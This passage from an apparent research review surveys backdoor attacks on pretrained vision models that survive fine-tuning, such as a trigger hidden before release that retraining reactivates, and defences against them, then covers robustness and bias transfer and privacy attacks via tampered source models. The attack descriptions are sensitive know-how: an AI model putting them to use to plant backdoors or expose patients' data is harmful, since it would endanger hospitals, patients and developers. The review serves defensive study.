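The publisher of a source model usually recommends which layers to freeze, and Yao and colleagues assume that an attacker would use this recommendation to protect the backdoor. Developers who don't trust the publisher should therefore not treat this advice as neutral.

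This version of the attack poses little risk to hospitals that fine-tune every layer. A face recognition system that compares embeddings may be more vulnerable, because it is often used without retraining. A trigger that imitates an employee's features should also bring an image's embedding close to the employee's stored one, but Yao and colleagues tested only classifiers.

### Surviving full fine-tuning

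*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack on developers who retrain every layer. The attacker first retrains some models to simulate what the developer will do, and looks for a faint pattern, spread over the whole image, that works as a trigger on them. The attacker then trains the source model on the expected task and the backdoor together, so that both use the same features. A final round of training suppresses the response to the trigger before release, but the developer's own retraining on clean data restores it.

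The attacker never sees the developer's images or controls the retraining, but must foresee the kind of task and the class to target, and have some similar images. Jin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who expects a developer to build a pneumonia detector and collects a few pneumonia X-rays from a public source.

They tested two cases in which the developer's images differed from the attacker's. In the first, the attacker prepared the backdoor with aerial photographs from RESISC45 and the developer retrained on UC Merced. The target class was "parking lot". In the second, the developer retrained on images of lymph node tissue from three hospitals and tested on a fourth. The target there was "no tumour", so a successful trigger hides a cancer. These are the flip rates for ResNet-50, with three earlier attacks for comparison:

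| Attack | Aerial photographs (UC Merced) | Tumour slides, unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 87.5% | 71.8% |
| Finetuning-Activated Backdoor | 17.9% | 58.3% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 12.3% | 63.3% |
| Latent backdoor | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The retrained models were still 89% accurate on ordinary aerial photographs and 88% accurate on ordinary slides.

The new attack succeeds far more often than the older ones on aerial photographs but only slightly more often on slides, where the results also varied a lot between runs. Two of the older attacks already survived full fine-tuning on slides, perhaps because a task with two classes is easier to subvert than one with 21. The new attack improves more clearly on concealment. On RESISC45, the trigger of the Finetuning-Activated Backdoor worked on 97% of images before retraining and 22% after, while that of Poison-then-Hide worked on 0.01%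 before and 87% after.

Other source models were harder to subvert. For DINOv2, the flip rate was 40% on both UC Merced and slides. For CLIP, the flip rate on UC Merced was 49%, and the attack success rate on slides was 73%, where a trigger that does nothing would score about 50%. Jin and colleagues think CLIP resists the attack better than ResNet-50 because CLIP's features shift more during fine-tuning.

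Retraining on a large dataset gave little protection against the backdoor. When the developer had about 200 times as many photographs of house numbers as the attacker, the attack success rate was still 55%, compared with roughly 10% for a trigger with no effect. Retraining with LoRA gave about the same result in a single run.

### Does learning the real task protect the backdoor?

Jin and colleagues credit much of the attack's success to training the backdoor alongside the real task. To test this, they saved copies of the source model at different points during poisoning. The backdoor was already strong when accuracy on the aerial task was still about 20%, so they could compare copies with similar backdoors but very different accuracy. Copies that were better at the real task kept more of the backdoor after clean retraining, with a correlation of 0.54.

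The correlation is moderate, and the more accurate copies presumably also had more training, which could explain part of it. Learning the task is also not enough for a backdoor to survive retraining. The Hibernated Backdoor's source model reached 68% accuracy on the same aerial task, but its trigger worked on only 12% of images after retraining. The choice of trigger mattered too. Random noise and a simple wave pattern both worked well during poisoning but largely stopped working after retraining.

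The paper also gives mathematical conditions under which a trigger that works on the attacker's rehearsal models will work on the developer's model. Jin and colleagues say these conditions do not explain how retraining reactivates the backdoor, so shared features remain a plausible explanation with some experimental support.

### Where the attack stops working

The attack failed completely in a test with two kinds of digit. The attacker prepared the backdoor on photographs of house numbers. When the developer retrained on house numbers as well, the flip rate was 45.2%. When the developer retrained on handwritten digits, it was 0.04%, although the model read 99.4% of them correctly. (The attack success rate was still 10.4% in that case, which is about the baseline.)

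So the images must look somewhat alike, even when the ten classes are the same. Chest X-rays from two hospitals resemble each other far more than house numbers resemble handwriting, and the attack did work on slides from an unseen hospital. It therefore seems likely that the attack could work on chest X-rays, but this is untested. AIDER would be harder to predict, since its pictures come from many sources. For a face classifier, the attacker would have to know which person to target and find photographs of them.

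The attack can also fail if the developer's training data includes clean, correctly labelled copies of the images the attacker poisoned. In one experiment, the flip rate was 99.6% with no such copies, 6.4% with copies of three quarters of the poisoned images, and zero with copies of all of them. With a quarter or a half, the rate varied greatly between runs. Such an overlap could occur by chance if an attacker and a hospital both used the same public X-ray collection.

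### Searching for the trigger

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences, mostly on ResNet-50 models retrained on RESISC45. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that an unusually small pattern can make the model predict, flagged none of the five source models and one of the five retrained ones. That detection was probably luck, because the real target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious.

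*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) presents DECREE, which examines the source model directly. It is designed for *encoders*, image models that lack a final classification layer and so have no classes to check. A typical backdoor makes an encoder represent every picture containing the trigger in almost the same way. Adding a trigger raised the average similarity between the embeddings of random pictures from 0.22 to only 0.29 in a clean encoder, but to 0.99 in a backdoored one. DECREE therefore searches for the smallest patch that makes all embeddings nearly alike and flags the encoder if that patch is very small.

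A tool like this is useful because checking a retrained model can miss a backdoor in the source model. Feng and colleagues built three classifiers on one backdoored encoder and ran Neural Cleanse on each. The anomaly index passed the threshold of 2 only for the classifier whose classes included the attacker's target (2.18, against 1.23 and 1.49 for the others).

DECREE flagged none of the Poison-then-Hide models, before or after retraining. It assumes the trigger is compact, but the Poison-then-Hide trigger is faint and covers the whole image. The attacker had also suppressed the model's response to the trigger before release, so the source model may have contained little for DECREE to detect.

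The exception was *CLIP-Inspector*, which Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) developed for organisations that pay an outside company to adapt CLIP to their task. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with the embedding of a piece of text for each class. The company can adapt it by *prompt tuning*, which freezes the large image and text networks and trains only a small part that adjusts the text. A dishonest company could hide a backdoor in that small part.

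For each class, CLIP-Inspector searches for a pattern that makes the model assign 1,000 unrelated photographs to that class. It limits how much each pixel may change, not how many pixels change, so it can reconstruct faint triggers that cover a whole picture. In a backdoored class, the search is unusually easy and the pattern works on nearly every photograph. The program combines these two signs into a score and flags the model if one class scores far above the rest.

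Jindal and colleagues report that CLIP-Inspector judged 47 of 50 models correctly, or 94%. Because 40 of the models had backdoors, a program that flagged every model would have scored 80%. CLIP-Inspector missed two of the 40 backdoored models, including one on the satellite land-cover dataset EuroSAT, and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean models. The researchers also tested an attacker who knew about the method and trained the model to respond only to the exact trigger. This reduced the attacker's own success rate from 98% to 64%, and CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoors reliably.

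Jin and colleagues adapted CLIP-Inspector to their own attack, and it flagged all five backdoored CLIP models. They then repaired the models by retraining them on pictures with the reconstructed trigger and the correct label. The attack success rate fell to 2.15%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was 95.07%. Since RESISC45 has 45 classes, a trigger with no effect would score about 2.2%, so the repair left no measurable backdoor. They report no results for clean CLIP models, so the false alarm rate in this setting is unknown.

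### Why CLIP-Inspector would struggle with two classes

CLIP-Inspector's usual rule would not work for a model that outputs only "pneumonia" or "normal". The rule measures how many standard deviations the most suspicious class lies above the average of all classes, and it flags the model if the answer is at least 2. With n classes, the largest possible answer comes when one class stands out and all the others tie:

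largest possible score = √(n − 1)

For two classes, this limit is 1, whatever the model contains. For AIDER's five classes, it is exactly 2, which the model could reach only if the other four classes had identical scores. Neural Cleanse has a similar problem with two classes.

If a tester doesn't compare classes, finding that a reconstructed pattern works well would prove little, because Hirano and colleagues found faint patterns that pushed most X-rays into a chosen diagnosis in networks without any backdoor. CLIP may offer a way round this because it accepts any text as a class, so the tester could add unrelated classes for comparison.

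### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Fine-pruning* tries to remove a backdoor without requiring the defender to know the trigger. It switches off the parts of the network that respond least to ordinary pictures, on the theory that a part reserved for the trigger stays inactive until the trigger appears. But if a backdoor shares features with the real task, those features are also active on ordinary pictures, so pruning will leave them in place.

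*MIMIC*, the method in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024), trains a new network from random weights to reproduce the suspect encoder's features on clean pictures. The trigger never appears in those pictures, so the new network should learn the encoder's good behaviour without its response to the trigger. The method concentrates on the layers whose outputs carry the most information about the final features, which are usually the last ones.

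*MARTINI*, from *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening*, reconstructs pictures that set off the backdoor and retrains the model on them with correct labels. It is designed to handle both fixed triggers and triggers that vary from picture to picture.

The table shows the attack success rates for Poison-then-Hide on ResNet-50 after each treatment. A trigger with no effect would score about 2%.

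| Treatment | Straight afterwards | After further clean retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, untreated | 0.01% | 87.1% |
| Source model, pruned | 0.2% | 60.5% |
| Source model, MIMIC with a clean reference | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Source model, MIMIC with a pruned reference | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| Retrained model, pruned | 20.1% | 47.6% |
| Retrained model, MIMIC with a clean reference | 0.3% | 6.7% |
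| Retrained model, MIMIC with a pruned reference | 2.9% | 25.1% |
| MARTINI | 99.9% | 81.5% |

Pruning the retrained model also lowered its accuracy from 92.9% to 61.7%. Further clean retraining restored the accuracy and brought back much of the backdoor. MARTINI cost about 30 points of accuracy and did not weaken the backdoor at all. (Its starting accuracy and success rate are identical to those of the source model before concealment, so this test may not have used the retrained model, as the paper's appendix states.)

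The MIMIC results may not be a fair test of the original method. Han and colleagues require the student network to start from random weights so that it inherits nothing. Jin and colleagues describe using a clean reference network to clean the backdoored one, which suggests that they started from the backdoored weights. If so, the backdoor's return is less surprising. A developer who already had a clean reference network could also use it instead of cleaning the backdoored one.

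In every MIMIC row, a model that looked clean right after treatment became less safe after retraining. A developer couldn't measure this, because calculating the attack's success rate requires the real trigger.

MARTINI and CLIP-Inspector's repair both retrain the model on a reconstructed trigger, so their opposite results probably depend on how closely the reconstruction matches the real trigger. Han and colleagues had similarly found that DECREE's reconstructed triggers were good enough to detect a backdoored encoder but too poor to remove the backdoor.

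*DeDe* filters a model's inputs without changing the model. It trains a second network, a decoder, to rebuild pictures from the suspect encoder's embeddings. If a picture contains a trigger, its embedding no longer describes what the picture shows, so the rebuilt version should not match the original. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that the decoder works well only if its training pictures resemble those that the encoder learned from.

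DeDe seemed to reduce the success rate of the Poison-then-Hide attack to 18% for ResNet-50 and 7% for CLIP, but it did so by rejecting most pictures, including 79% and 89% of the clean ones. The attack still worked on 96% and 66% of the triggered pictures that DeDe let through.

Blurring input images is a crude way to filter out a backdoor because it also makes the model less accurate. When Yao and colleagues tried it on latent backdoors, accuracy fell below 65% before the attack's success rate dropped below 20%.

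### Backdoored prompts for medical models

Prompt tuning is attractive to hospitals because it works with few labelled images. BAPLe, a backdoor attack that Hanif and colleagues introduced in 2024, exploits prompt tuning by training a prompt and a trigger together. The trigger combines faint noise with a small patch in a corner of the image. An attacker could offer prompt tuning as a service or publish a ready-made prompt for download.

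In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues repeated the attack in November 2026 with 32 images per class. Unlike Poison-then-Hide, it includes results for chest X-rays. The trigger made both X-ray models assign at least 99% of X-rays from other classes to the attacker's class on all three X-ray datasets. For tissue images, the rate was 82% to 98%. Accuracy on images without the trigger mostly stayed close to accuracy with a clean prompt, but on one X-ray dataset it fell from 58.5% to 47.2% for MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and reports.

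A backdoored prompt can also work on a model that the attacker never used. Khan and colleagues moved prompts and triggers between models without changing them. Those made on MedCLIP were almost as effective on BioMedCLIP as ones made for it directly, but those made on BioMedCLIP lost much of their effectiveness on MedCLIP. How well they transferred between two tissue models depended mostly on the dataset.

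Their proposed defence, DePLe, learns a new prompt from a small set of clean, labelled images. It also pushes the new prompt's class embeddings away from those of the suspect prompt, which marks a region to avoid. The table gives the share of triggered X-rays from other classes that the models assigned to the attacker's class:

| Model and X-ray dataset | No defence | Blurred images | DePLe |
|---|---|---|---|
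| MedCLIP, COVID-19 | 99.6% | 59.9% | 5.1% |
| MedCLIP, pneumonia | 99.5% | 51.8% | 33.4% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 99.1% | 55.6% | 19.2% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID-19 | 100% | 91.4% | 54.4% |
| BioMedCLIP, pneumonia | 99.9% | 73.3% | 30.8% |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 99.6% | 82.1% | 42.5% |

DePLe did better than blurring in all six cases and usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but most cases remained seriously vulnerable. On tissue images, the remaining attack success rates ranged from 21% to 67%. For one model, simple JPEG compression worked better than DePLe on two of the three datasets.

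Some of what remains is ordinary error, since the pneumonia classifiers were only about 60% accurate originally. The rest may arise because the trigger, which the attacker computed through the frozen image network, acts partly as a universal perturbation rather than strictly as a backdoor. Replacing the prompt would not remove that effect.

The simplest remedy would be to discard the suspect prompt and learn a new one from the same clean images. Khan and colleagues trained such a prompt and found that it lacked DePLe's gains in ordinary accuracy, but they don't report how well the trigger worked on it. So it is unclear how much of the protection comes from avoiding the old prompt and how much from replacing it.

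## Do a source model's robustness and biases pass to the models built from it?

A source model's robustness passes to a downstream model mainly when the developer freezes the copied layers. In the clearest test, full fine-tuning on ordinary images removed nearly all the robustness. Biases can be harder to remove, and some survived full fine-tuning on data that researchers had balanced to counteract them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from everyday photographs and faces, so how well it applies to X-rays is uncertain.

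### Training against attacks

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average error on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even after an attacker has altered every image. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, write the two goals in this way:

ordinary: min over θ of the average of error(x, y; θ)

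adversarial: min over θ of the average of [max over δ of error(x + δ, y; θ)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's alteration and ε the largest alteration allowed. The program can't find the worst δ exactly, so it approximates it by changing the image in several small steps that each raise the error, trimming the alteration whenever it exceeds ε. It then updates the weights using the altered image and the correct label. With ten steps per image, training takes about ten times as much computation, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025).

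Adversarial training gives only partial protection. In Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, an ordinary network classified 96.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none after an attack that changed pixels by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. An adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly and 45.8% under attack. Such networks classify every altered training image correctly, so much of the problem is that they don't generalise to new ones, and more data might help.

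### Inheriting robustness through frozen layers

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It classified 59% of ordinary photographs correctly and about 27% under an attack of up to 5 brightness levels. They then froze everything except the last layer, which they replaced and trained on ordinary CIFAR images, without any adversarial examples. (CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

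| New task | Source model | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.5% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained | 88.3% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 72.8% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarially trained | 68.9% | 15.2% |

Shafahi and colleagues say the CIFAR-10 model kept most of the source model's 27% accuracy under attack. That overstates how much robustness carried over, because choosing among ten classes is easier than choosing among 1,000. When they adversarially trained the same architecture directly on the new tasks, it scored 53.1% under attack on CIFAR-10 and 29.5% on CIFAR-100. Transfer therefore gives the developer roughly half the robustness of direct training, with almost no extra computation.

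The new model inherits robustness here because the robust frozen layers produce nearly the same output for an image and its altered version. In another test, Shafahi and colleagues took adversarially trained CIFAR networks, reset the last few blocks of layers and retrained those blocks on ordinary images. Robustness held up when they retrained only the final blocks but dropped suddenly as they retrained more.

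The size of the new dataset also mattered. With very few images per class, freezing a robust source model gave the best average of ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning on the new task gave more robustness.

One of their results shows that a test can easily overestimate robustness. They added five layers to an ordinary ImageNet model, and it seemed to resist the standard attack on 6.61% of CIFAR-100 images. A second attack, less prone to numerical problems, reduced that to zero. Models built on the robust source withstood both attacks.

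### Better accuracy is a separate benefit

A robust source model might make the downstream model more robust, more accurate on ordinary images, or both. Evidence for one benefit isn't evidence for the other, though studies of the two can look alike.

Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially trained a network on a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, then briefly on the new task. Compared with adversarial training from random weights, this raised accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100, and barely changed ordinary accuracy. When they adversarially trained only the last layer on the new task, accuracy under attack was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, still slightly better than adversarially training the whole network from random weights.

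The gain depended little on ImageNet containing the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. Removing 153 related classes from the pretraining data lowered accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point.

Salman and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on 12 datasets of everyday images and did not test whether the downstream models resisted attack. With frozen layers, the best robust source model beat the best ordinary one by 95.5% to 81.3% on CIFAR-10 and by 44.2% to 38.5% on aircraft types. Full fine-tuning reduced these leads to 1 point and 0.1 points. The robust source models transferred better despite being less accurate on ImageNet. For one architecture, adversarial training cut ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 97.3%.

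The best value of ε, measured as the total change to an image, was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets. Salman and colleagues suggest that it depends on how fine the differences between classes are, because a model that has learned to ignore changes smaller than ε will also ignore real differences of that size. To test this, they removed fine detail from all the datasets by shrinking the images to CIFAR's resolution and enlarging them again. The effect of ε on the other datasets then became much like its effect on CIFAR.

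Mouton and colleagues found that medical images contain faint patterns that help with diagnosis. They also found that a tiny change to an image can reverse these patterns. A source model trained to ignore faint patterns might resist attacks on X-rays better but diagnose less accurately, which is a reason for caution.

### The cost of adapting to the new task

Freezing the layers preserves robustness but limits how well the model can learn the new task. Shafahi and colleagues looked for a compromise. They let all the layers change but penalised the model for moving its features away from those of the robust source:

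error on the new task + λ × distance between the new features and the source's features

A larger λ keeps the model closer to its source model. This was tried with a source model adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and then retrained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels.

| Training on the new task | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
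|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| λ = 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| λ = 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| λ = 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| λ = 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Frozen layers | 72.1% | 17.7% |

The setting in the first row is almost the same as ordinary full fine-tuning, and the model loses nearly all its robustness. With λ at 0.005, the model is as robust as the frozen model and seven points more accurate. Beyond that, each gain in accuracy lowers robustness.

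DELTA, the fine-tuning method that Chin and colleagues tested, uses a similar penalty. With an ordinary source model, it preserved that model's weakness to attack. Keeping a new model close to its source can therefore protect it or leave it vulnerable, depending on which source the developer chose.

Models that start from an ordinary source face a similar trade-off. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer with seven methods and attacked it repeatedly during training, changing pixels by at most one brightness level. On Caltech-256, a set of images of everyday objects, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% after 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%. Accuracy on unaltered images kept improving and reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues think the model first uses its pretrained features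 and later picks up fragile patterns in the new images.

The trade-off was mild on CIFAR-10 and steeper on datasets of bird species and dog breeds, where the differences between classes are small. Methods that train small added components or only a few of the existing weights often gave a better balance than full fine-tuning, as LoRA did on four of five datasets.

A difference in attackers explains why this seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, who found LoRA models more vulnerable than fully fine-tuned ones. Their attacker prepares the attack on the public source model, so a downstream model that keeps the source's weights is easier to attack. Li and colleagues' attacker already has the downstream model's weights and doesn't need it to resemble the source. A developer who publishes a model could reasonably choose a different fine-tuning method from one who keeps it secret.

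### Predicting robustness from ImageNet

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) tested whether developers can use attacks on ImageNet to choose a robust public model. It compared eight ResNet-50 models, one trained on labelled ImageNet photographs and seven on the same photographs without labels. None had adversarial training. The researchers measured the percentage of its accuracy that each model lost under attack, on ImageNet and on everyday image tasks, and ranked the models by that loss.

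| Attack | Rank correlation, only last layer trained | Rank correlation, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A separate change for each image | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| One universal perturbation | 0.83 | 0.88 |

When only the last layer changed, the correlation across both kinds of attack was 0.93, so the ImageNet test was a good predictor. After full fine-tuning, the test barely predicted weakness to attacks computed for each image, but it still predicted weakness to universal perturbations. This fits Ban and Dong's finding that a single pattern aimed at the earliest layers can still work after fine-tuning, because those layers change least. The figure of 0.12 is a rough estimate because it comes from only eight models.

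Fine-tuning changed how these models ranked in robustness but did not make them weaker overall. The average loss of accuracy under per-image attacks was 60% with frozen layers and 49% after full fine-tuning.

The ImageNet test was also a poor predictor of robustness in segmentation. With frozen layers, attacks cut every model's score on one standard dataset by about three quarters, regardless of pretraining. A team that maps floods or buildings from the air can't assume that a source model's robustness in classification will carry over.

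### Does a robust source still help after adversarial fine-tuning?

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 source models, including five robust ones that were adversarially trained. It trained every model on the new task with two versions of adversarial training, then tested the results on ordinary images, three kinds of attack and common faults such as blur. Robust sources took the top three places when only the last layer changed, and when full fine-tuning lasted five passes through the data. After 50 passes of full fine-tuning, a large ConvNeXt with ordinary ImageNet pretraining ranked first among the 80 combinations of source model and training version, and the best robust source ranked ninth.

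Longer training raised scores far more than a robust source did. Averaged over all six datasets and five test conditions, the best model scored about 66% after 50 training passes, compared with about 41% after five passes and 43% with frozen layers. A robust source is therefore mainly useful for saving computing power.

Starting from an ordinary source can go badly wrong, however. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, found that adversarial fine-tuning sometimes keeps a model from learning the new task at all. The attack distorts the images before the model has adapted to them. Their remedy begins with ordinary fine-tuning and gradually raises ε to its full value, here 4 brightness levels. These are the results for ResNet-50:

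| Task | Full ε throughout: ordinary images | Full ε throughout: under attack | Gradual ε: ordinary images | Gradual ε: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 8.4% | 2.9% | 53.1% | 11.1% |
| Cars | 4.2% | 2.9% | 70.0% | 19.3% |
| Birds | 49.2% | 19.4% | 70.1% | 19.6% |
| Dogs | 57.1% | 19.8% | 69.1% | 15.9% |
| Caltech-256 | 67.5% | 40.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |

The gradual method worked on the two tasks that had failed. On dogs and Caltech-256, it raised ordinary accuracy but lowered robustness, so the trade-off remained.

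Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, cite an earlier defence that raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. They try to avoid this trade-off with ZePAD, which combines two adversarially fine-tuned public models with a third network trained only on clean local images, and gives more weight to whichever is more confident.

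Across 11 source models pretrained on CIFAR-10, ZePAD averaged 93.6% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.3% for the baseline. On ordinary pictures of traffic signs, it averaged 94.5%, compared with 79.2%. Much of that gain probably comes from the third network, which learns the new task directly. ZePAD is designed to defend against attacks prepared on a public source model. Running its three networks on a drone would be difficult.

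### The gap in medical and aerial evidence

Among these studies of robustness, only *A Guide to Robust Generalization* includes overhead images, while the others used everyday images. The paper's best model on its land-use dataset scored above 80% in all five test conditions, which is encouraging for aerial classifiers. But all its models had adversarial training on the new task, so this is not evidence that their robustness came from the source model.

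Most medical studies have not tested whether a source model's robustness passes to the models built from it. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, combined adversarial training with varied copies of the training images. On mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound, their method resisted attacks better than six alternatives and kept high accuracy on ordinary images. That robustness came from training on the medical images themselves. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) studies the robustness of four frozen models on ChestX-ray14, three pretrained on medical images and one on ImageNet. A direct test would compare an adversarially trained ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, after retraining both on the same X-rays.

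### Biases that the new data do not contain

A developer can check a new dataset for misleading patterns and still end up with a model that relies on them. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* explains why with a simple linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of one training image:

change in weights = −(learning rate) × (prediction − correct answer) × image

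All the changes are therefore combinations of the training images. Training never alters the source model's response to a pattern that is at right angles to all of those images, and such patterns must exist whenever there are fewer images than pixels. With 1,800 X-rays of 224 × 224 pixels, the model's response would stay the same along at least 48,376 of the 50,176 independent directions. Deep networks are not linear, so this example illustrates the problem but does not prove that it occurs in them.

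The researchers first planted a bias by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet. They left the labels correct, so the square became a clue for "dog". They trained a ResNet-18 on these pictures and retrained it on various datasets of everyday images without the square. They then added the square to images that the retrained models classified correctly and counted how many were now misclassified. On every dataset, the square caused more errors than it did in models built from a clean source, and full fine-tuning again weakened the effect. Putting the square on more of the ImageNet dogs made the source model more sensitive to it, but did not consistently do the same to the downstream models.

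They also tried to remove the bias by adding the square to the new training images equally often in every class, so that it no longer predicted the class. This removed the bias with full fine-tuning but only partly with frozen layers. A developer could do this only for a bias they already knew about.

A bias in face pictures was harder to remove. The researchers trained a source model to tell young faces from old ones, using 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. It learned to associate men with "old" and women with "young". They then retrained it on three new sets of faces, one with only women, one with 80% women and one with half women and half men. Within each sex, half the people were old and half were young. In every case, the retrained model relied on sex more than one built from a balanced source did, even after full fine-tuning. This may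 be because the features that distinguish men from women overlap with those that show age, which makes them harder to ignore than a yellow square.

Pictures of cats and dogs gave a similar result. In the biased source data, people often appeared with dogs but never with cats. After retraining on pictures without people, the model was still biased towards predicting "dog" when a person was present. This happened both with frozen layers and with full fine-tuning.

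The last experiments used ImageNet models that nobody had tampered with. These models associate a chain-like pattern with the class "chain-link fence" and a round yellow shape with "tennis ball". The researchers laid each pattern over CIFAR-10 test pictures, which include neither class. Under both kinds of retraining, models that started from ImageNet then predicted some classes far too often, while models trained from random weights were hardly affected. The fence pattern had similar effects on models for birds, flowers, food and scenes.

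These patterns work rather like an unintended backdoor. The study did not test X-rays or aerial photographs, but fences and round objects appear in drone images. A developer could run the same check on an aerial classifier by adding such patterns to test images and comparing its predictions with those of a model trained from random weights.

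## Can a tampered source model expose private training images?

A supplier who tampers with a source model can learn a lot about the images a developer later uses to retrain it. In tests, researchers have detected whether those images included a particular person, confirmed that specific images were among them, and recovered recognisable images from the retrained weights. The three main studies of such tampering did not test it on medical images. *Differential privacy*, a training method that limits the influence of any one image, restricts the leak, but it makes chest X-ray models that start from ImageNet much less accurate.

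### Three kinds of leak

For membership inference, the attacker needs a copy of the exact image being checked. Property inference can show whether a dataset contains photographs of a particular person. The attacker needs other photographs of that person but doesn't need any from the dataset. Data reconstruction recovers the training images themselves.

Removing names from X-rays doesn't make them fully anonymous. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* found that a network can tell when two chest X-rays come from the same patient.

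*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference is not a significant privacy risk because it concerns the dataset as a whole, not a particular person. This argument is reasonable for a property such as the proportion of women, but Tian, Suya and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference*, also tested for the presence of one individual.

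Retrained models leak some information even when nobody has tampered with the source model. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) fine-tuned an ordinary ImageNet model on images of lymph node tissue. With eight training images per class, one standard attack identified 97% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of other images. With 16 per class, it identified 71%. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) found that the risk falls as a power law as the number of images per class grows, so a hospital with thousands of X-rays per diagnosis has a much lower baseline risk.

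Reconstruction is also possible when nobody has tampered with the source model. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) starts with a classifier trained on a frozen model's features. It works out the training images' features from the classifier's weights, then looks for images that produce those features.

### Detecting whether a person is in the data

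Tian and colleagues' attack exploits the first layer that the developer retrains. Each weight in that layer multiplies one feature from the frozen layers below, and each training image changes the weight by

change in weight = −(learning rate) × (error signal) × (feature)

Retraining doesn't change a weight if the feature it multiplies is zero. The supplier therefore trains the source model to make a few chosen features very large for images of the target person and zero for all other images. After retraining, the weights attached to these features will have changed only if the developer's data included images of the target.

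An attacker who can read the retrained weights compares them with their starting values. If the developer started the layer from random weights that the attacker doesn't know, the attacker instead checks how widely the retrained weights vary, because large updates spread them out. An attacker who can only query the model trains hundreds of similar models, half with the target's images and half without, then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their outputs.

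Tian and colleagues retrained models on 10,000 face photographs, of which 10 or 100 showed the target person or group. The AUC is the probability that the attacker gives a higher score to a model trained with the target's images than to one trained without them.

| Source model | New task | Target | 10 images, honest source | 10 images, tampered source | 100 images, honest source | 100 images, tampered source |
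|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Gender | One person | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | Smiling or not | One person | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | Age group | One person | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | Smiling or not | Older people | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | Age group | Asian people | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.0 |

The best query-only attack scored above 0.9 when the data included at least 50 images of the target. Tampering lowered the source models' accuracy by at most 0.9 points and did not make the retrained models less accurate.

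A developer could easily detect this version by running random images through the source model and looking for features that are almost always zero. Tian and colleagues therefore made a stealthier version, in which the chosen features have ordinary values for most images and larger ones for the target. Standard anomaly detectors found fewer than 10% of the target's images in nearly all tests. The attack was weaker but still worked, with an AUC above 0.95 on the gender task when there were at least 50 images of the target person.

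The attack assumes that the developer freezes the lower layers and that the supplier knows which ones. Full fine-tuning would change the features during training, so images of other people might also change the telltale weights. The supplier also prepared each source model with 261 to 342 photographs of the target person. Few patients have that many chest X-rays, so targeting a broader group might be more practical in a hospital.

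### Marking particular images in advance

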